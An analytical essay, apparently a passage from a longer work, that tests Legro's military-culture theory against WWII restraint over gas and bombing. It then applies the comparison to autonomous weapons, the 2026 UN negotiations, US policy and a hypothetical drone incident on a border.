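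Fear of retaliation was weak here, though Japan could have gassed Chinese civilians in reply. An army's dislike of gas and a moral stigma against it would both predict what happened. Adding the two Japanese cases would therefore mean that culture predicts eight or nine of the ten cases correctly, depending on how one describes the bombers' beliefs, while guessing the same outcome every time would get six right.

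### Deterrence and the British debates on gas

The usual explanation for why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other is that each could retaliate. Both had stocks of gas and crowded cities within reach of enemy bombers, and neither could expect to win the war with a first strike. On this view, an army's opinion of gas was secondary, because even an army enthusiastic about gas would have hesitated to use it.

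Some evidence from the German side supports this. Germany had developed tabun, a nerve agent far more lethal than mustard gas, and the Allies had nothing like it. Otto Ambros, a chemist and director at IG Farben, said after the war that he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably knew how to make it too. If his account is accurate, Hitler was partly deterred by the fear that the Allies had tabun.

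Britain's behaviour in 1940 fits deterrence less well, because Britain considered using gas first when Germany was at its strongest in the air and well able to retaliate. In June, with invasion apparently close, the head of the army, General John Dill, proposed using mustard gas on German troops as they came ashore, even if Germany had not used it. His staff objected, partly because Britain would lose its moral standing, especially in the United States, and he withdrew the paper. Churchill took up the idea about two weeks later, and Britain prepared aircraft to spray the beaches.

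The episode also fits poorly with Legro's argument, because Dill, who proposed using gas, led the service that supposedly disliked it most. His staff's reaction shows that he did not speak for the whole army, but the threat of invasion was enough to make its most senior officer set aside the usual objections.

Churchill again considered using gas in the summer of 1944, when German V-1 flying bombs were falling on London. On 6 July he asked the Chiefs of Staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He would use it only if Britain's survival was at stake or if it would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed the moral objection as a matter of fashion, saying that people had accepted gas and condemned the bombing of open cities in the previous war, but now did the reverse.

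The Chiefs replied at the end of July that gas would not be decisive. In Normandy it might help briefly, but it would then slow the Allied advance. They expected Germany to retaliate against the troops, the ports and London. They accepted that the Allies could drop far more gas on German cities than Germany could on British ones, but thought the German authorities could control their frightened population, and were less sure that British civilians would put up with the same treatment. Churchill was unconvinced, but wrote that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

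In their reply, the Chiefs cited military merit and fear of retaliation. They didn't mention habit, but officers rarely give habit as a reason. One part of their argument suggests that they judged gas by a stricter standard than their preferred weapons. For years the RAF had justified bombing German cities partly on the ground that it would break civilian morale, but when Churchill suggested gas, the Chiefs were confident that German morale would hold.

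Still, most of the Chiefs' arguments were reasonable. Gas would have complicated a fast advance, and by July 1944 the Allies were winning without it. The documents show directly that the Chiefs weighed the military merit of gas and the risk of retaliation. It is plausible to infer that their services' beliefs swayed that judgment, and the argument about morale is the best evidence for this.

Legro's main reply to the deterrence account is that expected retaliation did not stop Britain from bombing. Before the war, British planners feared that German air attacks would kill hundreds of thousands of people within weeks. Churchill shared their respect for German air power, yet his Cabinet approved bombing the Ruhr. If fear of retaliation alone had decided policy, Britain should have been at least as careful with bombs as with gas.

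A defender of deterrence can accept this and say that governments weigh the likely harm from retaliation against the benefit of the attack. Explosive bombs seemed likely to destroy factories, while gas added little that explosives and incendiaries could not achieve. With this change, the theory can explain the outcomes, but it depends heavily on the benefit governments expected from each weapon. In 1940 the RAF's expectations of bombing came largely from doctrine and very little from evidence, so culture could still have influenced the outcome in the way Legro describes.

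### Stigma and the clear line

The political scientist Richard Price offers a different account in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He asks why governments treated gas as a special category when shells and flamethrowers also kill horribly. Part of his answer is that governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had used such shells in war. Gas was therefore already considered illegitimate when the First World War began, and people still associated avoiding it with being "civilized" after the war.

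Price and Nina Tannenwald developed the argument in a 1996 chapter that compares gas with nuclear weapons. In their view, deterrence cannot fully explain the restraint on gas, because it assumes that gas is something to be deterred in a way that other weapons are not. A stigma can also have an effect long before a cabinet discusses using a weapon, by discouraging governments from paying for it and officers from making a career in it. The forces are then poorly prepared to use it when war comes.

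Legro uses the armies' lack of interest in gas as evidence for the influence of culture. If stigma caused some of that lack of interest, he has a serious difficulty, because the two explanations are not really rivals and scoring one against the other understates the effect of norms. His best defence is that officers at the time complained of gas as a nuisance that slowed armies and took money from other weapons. That does not read like moral revulsion, though people do not always know, or write down, why they find something distasteful.

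A weapon can carry a stigma even if people still consider using it. Legro uses "taboo" for the disapproval that the public and other states attach to a weapon, and notes that armed forces may go on thinking about it. Dill and Churchill both thought about gas in practical terms. For Churchill, the stigma was mainly a political obstacle, in the form of clergy and American opinion, and it is hard to say how much weaker his opponents would have been without it.

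The economist Thomas Schelling gave a simpler reason for restraint in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Enemies who cannot negotiate need a limit that is obvious to both. A rule allowing some gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". The same reasoning helps explain why the limit on bombing, which had no such clear line, was fragile.

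Legro replies that if the gas limit's strength lay in its clarity, even accidental use should have endangered it, since the two sides had not agreed to ignore any smaller amount. Yet the limit survived the mustard gas at Jasło and the reports of gas use from the Soviet front, because the German command chose to treat it as intact.

Schelling's point about clear lines still has some force. The German command could more easily dismiss a few gas casualties as an aberration because everyone knew that normal conduct meant not using gas. After bombs fell on London in August 1940, the two sides had no equally obvious limit to return to. A clear line makes a limit easier to restore if both sides want to restore it, and Legro's theory is about why they might want to.

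### The critics of cultural explanations

The political scientist Michael Desch made the most prominent general attack on cultural explanations like Legro's in *Culture Clash* (1998). He argued that cultural theories at best supplement realism, and that their supporters had chosen cases that could not show which theory was better. The gas cases are open to this objection because culture, deterrence and stigma all predict the same outcome. The cases of British bombing and German submarines are much less open to it.

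Duffield replied that Desch applied a double standard by expecting cultural theories to succeed in cases that were hard for them without expecting the same of realism. He also thought Desch defined realism too broadly by including organization theory, which explains behaviour by organizations' rules and procedures more than by material power. This matters for Legro because organization theory is the closest rival to his explanation. If it belongs to realism, evidence that military bureaucracies pushed for escalation would support realism.

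Desch had also complained that culture is hard to define and measure, but Duffield pointed out that power is no easier. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, counted population, territory, resources, economic and military strength, political stability and competence among a state's capabilities, without saying which mattered most. Realism's score of three out of eight therefore depends on a researcher's judgement at least as much as culture's score of seven does.

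Desch conceded that culture may explain more in some circumstances, including when states act against what their strategic position requires and when that position points to no single policy. Germany's early submarine campaign fits the first case, according to Legro, because the navy pressed for escalation before it had enough submarines to benefit. Gas arguably fits the second. Desch's concession therefore covers much of what Legro set out to explain.

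Alexander Downes's work on why states attack civilians poses a more specific challenge. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main causes. Governments attack civilians in long, costly wars of attrition because they become desperate to win and to reduce their own losses, and in wars of conquest because those civilians might resist or rebel. His book *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) applies the argument to cases including the blockade of Germany in the First World War and the bombing of Japan. *Victims of War*, a review of the book in The Wilson Quarterly, says Downes considers military culture unimportant. The reviewer calls him a reductionist for seeking a single set of explanations for something so complex.

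Desperation explains the firebombing of Japan better than a doctrine of precision bombing does. It also fits the RAF's shift in February 1942 to bombing aimed mainly at German civilian morale, when Britain had been at war for more than two years and had few other ways to strike Germany. It fits the first breaches less well. The British Cabinet approved the attack on the Ruhr five days into the campaign in the west, in fear of a sudden defeat and not after a long war of attrition. The German navy began pressing for unrestricted attacks on merchant ships in the first month of the war, when Germany was winning in Poland and had hardly fought Britain.

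## What the comparison implies for limits on military AI and autonomous weapons

Legro's writings from the 1990s do not discuss artificial intelligence. When he looked ahead in 1994, he was thinking of the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, comes closest to applying the gas and bombing precedents to them. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre compares past attempts to ban weapons and concludes that a ban is more likely to last if the weapon seems horrible and offers little military advantage, and if few states need to cooperate. He also finds that simple rules work best.

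Scharre and Megan Lamberth applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), where a weapon's military value means the value states perceive in it. If Legro is right, a government's estimate of the military value of autonomous weapons will come largely from its armed services and will reflect how they like to fight. This is an inference that nobody can yet check in opened archives, as Legro could check his argument for 1939 and 1940.

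### How strong today's limits are

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In September 2026 its 128 parties agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and in November they met in Geneva to decide what to do next. One can assess the result using Legro's criteria of specificity, durability and concordance, although his own ratings stop in 1939.

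The text is not very specific. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and fatally attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The expert group's earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered only a "functionally integrated" combination. The legal scholar Aurel Sari explains why the change matters in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The older wording left out, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that could fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may attack, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, it may therefore be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon.

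The accompanying rules also lost some of their clearest parts. An August draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026). On the last day of the September talks, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to a Washington Post report summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. Turkey then said, according to a UN transcript, that the remaining references to human judgment and control set no legal standard beyond existing law. A commander could hardly tell from such a text whether an attack had broken it. That makes it far more like the 1939 limit on bombing,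 with its disputes over which cities were "defended", than like the rule against gas.

The limit has little durability either, because the weapons came before the rule. Scharre counted at least thirty countries with defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles or aircraft without a human decision on each target. Activists say armed drones have also struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but not yet on a wide scale, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Governments banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had fired one in war, but it is largely too late to ban autonomous weapons before their first use.

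Concordance is better and has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the coalition also reports wide support in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states.

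But the United States, Russia and Israel, all big arms producers, opposed the binding rules that about 100 countries wanted at the November conference (Farge, Reuters, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March. Since the convention works by consensus, any one party can block a decision.

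*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. It relies partly on unnamed delegates, and its publisher, Lex International, wants a treaty. By this account, a majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms, and by half past three the states had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. Farge confirms the main point, that the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

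On Legro's scale, this is at best a weak norm with many supporters. A stronger text would not necessarily hold, since Germany had accepted the London Protocol but the limit on submarine warfare broke down within weeks of the start of the war.

American national policy is another limit, but the government can change it alone. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before use. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had published none by late September, according to the Xinhua correspondent Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. Several provisions of the 2023 version resembled those that American diplomats were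 removing from the UN text. The government may have been preparing to loosen its rules at home, or it may only have objected to making them an international obligation.

The United States and China also discussed human control when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, neither side's written statements contained it. The promises about bombing in September 1939 were at least public and written down. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on a much clearer limit in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear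 weapons. An officer would know what this limit forbids, though it covers only a small part of military AI.

### Which services want these weapons

The evidence on what the American services want is mixed. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald trace the US arsenal of unmanned weapons to beliefs, including the services' ideas about their own identity and the hope of sparing American lives. This is close to Legro's explanation of why a service develops some weapons and neglects others.

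Services led by pilots were slow to adopt drones. In 2008 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, complained that getting more surveillance aircraft to the war zones was "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in old ways. The navy landed an experimental unmanned jet on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but three years later it turned the planned successor into a tanker for refuelling piloted fighters. The navy needed tankers, so this choice may have been as much practical as cultural.

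In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Macdonald and Schneider also surveyed American troops who direct air strikes. These troops tended to prefer aircraft with pilots on board to drones, especially when friendly soldiers were under fire. The drones had remote pilots, so the survey did not measure attitudes to machines that choose their own targets. It also came before the full-scale war in Ukraine, which may have changed many officers' minds.

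Much of the recent pressure for autonomy has come from civilians. In 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to buy and use small drones much faster. Legro allows for this kind of intervention in peacetime, as when Inskip overruled the RAF in 1937. But his theory, in which political leaders mostly take their preferences from the services, does not predict that those leaders will be the ones pushing for autonomy.

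Chinese military writers have been more openly enthusiastic. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and officers write of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI supports everything from surveillance to command and weapons. But Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts saw serious technical obstacles. Such articles are weaker evidence than the internal plans and exercises that Legro used. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army could favour machines that follow orders exactly, or it could count against machines that choose targets for themselves. An analyst who already knew what China had decided could make either description of its military culture fit that decision.

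Ukraine and Russia offer a more direct test of whether a service built around a weapon argues for it as the RAF did for bombing. Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch in 2024, and Russia established its own in 2025. Robert Brovdi, who took command of the Ukrainian branch in June 2025, has said that the branch has about 2 percent of the country's military personnel but accounts for about a third of the enemy targets hit. Trenchard made similar claims for the bomber, but Brovdi's rests on better evidence, because Ukrainian units record their strikes on video and earn points for confirmed hits. The videos don't show how much those hits contribute to winning the war.

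The new branch does promote its weapon, but that weapon is the drone, and most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots. Drones often fly autonomously only for the last part of the flight, after a person has chosen the target, so that they can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link. Jamming gives the drone forces a strong reason to want more autonomy. Yet their skilled pilots may come to resist machines that replace them, much as many American airmen did.

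Governments' positions in Geneva give little support to Legro's argument. Russia opposed binding rules for years before it had a drone branch, and the United States opposes them although its services have often been unenthusiastic about unmanned weapons. A realist would explain this opposition by pointing out that both countries make advanced arms and may expect to gain from them.

### A hypothetical incident on a border

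Suppose two neighbouring states are fighting over a disputed province, and each has promised to keep autonomous weapons out of the other's recognized territory. A drone from the northern state loses its radio link, drifts over the border, mistakes a bus for an army truck and kills nine civilians. No case has occurred in this form, and what follows extends the patterns Legro found in the Second World War.

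The northern service's beliefs would have influenced the drone's behaviour long before the flight, when somebody decided whether it should attack or turn back if it lost contact or could not identify a target. Legro argues that Lemp torpedoed the liner *Athenia* because his training had taught him to seize opportunities, and programmers can build the same attitude into an autonomous weapon. Every drone with the same software might then repeat what was, in Lemp's case, one captain's error.

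Scharre gives an example of how much an organization's habits matter. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Scharre contrasts the Patriot crews with those of the navy's Aegis system, who trained to keep much closer human control over a similarly automated weapon. The navy had learned from its own disaster in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's crew had made the decision to fire. Close human control therefore does not prevent such mistakes, and a service's attitude to automation can change after one.

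After the attack on the bus, a northern service that relied on such drones would probably blame enemy jamming, propose a software fix and argue against grounding the rest. A service that distrusted the drones would have less to lose by admitting the fault. It might ground them and contact the other side at once, as the Allied commander reportedly did after the gas release at Anzio. Legro describes Germany trying to reassure an enemy in a similar way in July 1941. The Soviet Union had cited a captured German manual on gas attacks as proof that Germany was about to launch one. Germany's official news agency quickly replied that the manual was only a training guide, which the Geneva Protocol allowed.

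The limit's survival would also depend on the southern state. If its officers wanted to use autonomous weapons across the border, they would stress that a machine goes where someone sends it and cite the deaths as grounds for lifting the ban. If they disliked the weapons, they would be more willing to believe that the drone had malfunctioned. In August 1940, the small number of aircraft over London suggested an accident to anyone willing to consider that explanation. A single drone would not provide similar evidence, and the southern officers could not inspect its software.

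A recent accident shows how readily a government can accept an innocent explanation. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. Poland and NATO soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Ukraine depended on those missiles, and President Volodymyr Zelensky at first denied that it was one of his. The episode resembles Legro's pattern, but ordinary interests explain it just as well, since NATO did not want a war with Russia and Ukraine did not want to alienate Poland.

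Speed would raise the services' organizational salience, because it leaves outsiders less time to question their advice. A southern minister might have minutes to decide whether more drones were coming, and would depend on the service to interpret the sensor data. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the research organization RAND, describes a single wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

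Autonomy also means that some decisions are made before a war starts. Officials can ask then what a drone will do when it loses contact, which targets it may attack and who can recall it, and they have more time and outside advice than they would during the fighting. Automation could therefore give civilians more influence over how force is used, if they ask these questions while they can still change the answers.

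### Where the comparison breaks down

Violations of a limit on autonomous weapons can be harder to detect than gas attacks, which leave burns, or submarine attacks on liners, which leave survivors. An attack by an autonomous drone can look exactly like one by a remote pilot, and the difference may be a setting that an operator changed that morning. Inspectors would need access to software that states keep secret and could alter after the inspection. A limit on autonomy might therefore fail without either side noticing, which could not have happened with the limit on bombing. Secrecy can be stabilizing because nobody retaliates for a violation they have not noticed, but a government that suspects cheating may cheat in turn.

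Autonomy is also useful in many different weapons, and a navy may trust software to shoot down incoming missiles but object to it in a fighter aircraft. Legro could usually describe a service as having one attitude to gas. With autonomous weapons, a researcher would have to assess a service's attitude to each use separately and commit to a prediction beforehand, because otherwise the theory could fit almost any outcome.

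Private companies also hold much of the expertise. Early in 2026 the Defense Department, which used Anthropic's AI models on classified networks, insisted that the company allow every lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Within hours the department reached an agreement with a rival, OpenAI. Anthropic later sued.

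The armed services of 1939 had no equivalent supplier with its own beliefs about how they should fight and the technical knowledge to argue for them. In principle, such a supplier weakens a service's monopoly of expertise and so its salience, but the dispute also showed how quickly a government can turn to another company. Like the German army's complaints about gas, Amodei's objection concerns whether the weapon works well enough. Gas remained poorly suited to fast armoured warfare throughout the war, whereas AI may become reliable enough within a few years to remove the objection.

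### Legro's remedy

In his 1994 article, Legro noted that governments had put considerable effort into agreements such as hotlines and into technical safeguards such as electronic locks on nuclear weapons. He argued that leaders must also find out what their armed services believe about fighting and, where necessary, change beliefs that conflict with national aims. He suggested that civilian experts, with authority from the highest level of government, should review operational plans because those plans limit leaders' choices in advance.

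For autonomous weapons, such reviewers would need to read target lists, default settings and exercise results as well as the plans. They might also ask whether a plan would still work if the government forbade autonomous attacks. If not, a cabinet could be in Churchill's position in 1940, with one well-developed way of attacking and few alternatives. The approvals required by the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 do not provide this check, because they cover individual weapons and not the war plans that depend on them.

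Legro recognized that this would be hard. Officers form their beliefs among themselves, and no domestic competitor can replace the military if those beliefs serve the country badly. Political appointees who spend four years in Washington sometimes struggle to get even explicit orders obeyed. He also did not want reviews to politicize the armed forces. AI makes the reviews harder to staff, since many of the people who understand the software work for companies that hope to sell it. The software may also change after a review is finished.

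The remedy also assumes that the civilians will want restraint at least as much as the officers do. In July 1944 Churchill pressed for a serious look at using gas, and the Chiefs of Staff talked him out of it. Civilian reviewers who agreed with him might have removed one of the main obstacles to gas warfare.
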